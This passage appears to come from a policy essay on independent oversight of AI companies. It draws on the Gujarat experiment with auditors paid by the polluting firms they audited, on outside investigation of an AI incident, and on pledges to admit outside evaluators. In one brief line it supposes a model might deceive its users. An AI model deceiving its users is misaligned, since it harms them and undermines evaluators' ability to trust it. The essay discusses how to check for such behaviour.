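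Although the investigators refused a fee, they still had a financial and professional stake in OpenAI's response because OpenAI controlled their access to this incident and any later one. Soon after the attack became public, METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

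### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

The best evidence on how an auditor's position affects an audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

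Roughly half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not.

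The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old system, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues had not changed the legal limits or the penalties, so the likely explanation is that honest reports exposed those plants to existing penalties.

The experiment does not show which part of the reform mattered most, because the treated plants received random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. An auditor who was chosen at random but never checked might have little reason to work carefully.

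Applying the Gujarat result to AI takes some caution. A technician can measure smoke from the same chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable number. No equivalent instrument measures whether a model would deceive its users, and two competent, honest evaluators could reach different verdicts. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the work, while few outside organisations can examine the largest AI models, and random assignment helps little with only two or three candidates. The cleaner air in Gujarat also depended on a regulator with the power to punish.

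### Promises to admit outside evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding evaluators in a company addresses the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation, because they can see training runs as they happen and are not limited to six days to learn how the records work. But they would still depend on the company to admit them and keep them informed. Under the Gujarat rules, someone other than the company would also choose and pay the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of their tests.

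Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, whereas a polluting plant in Gujarat could face state action once an honest auditor had reported it.
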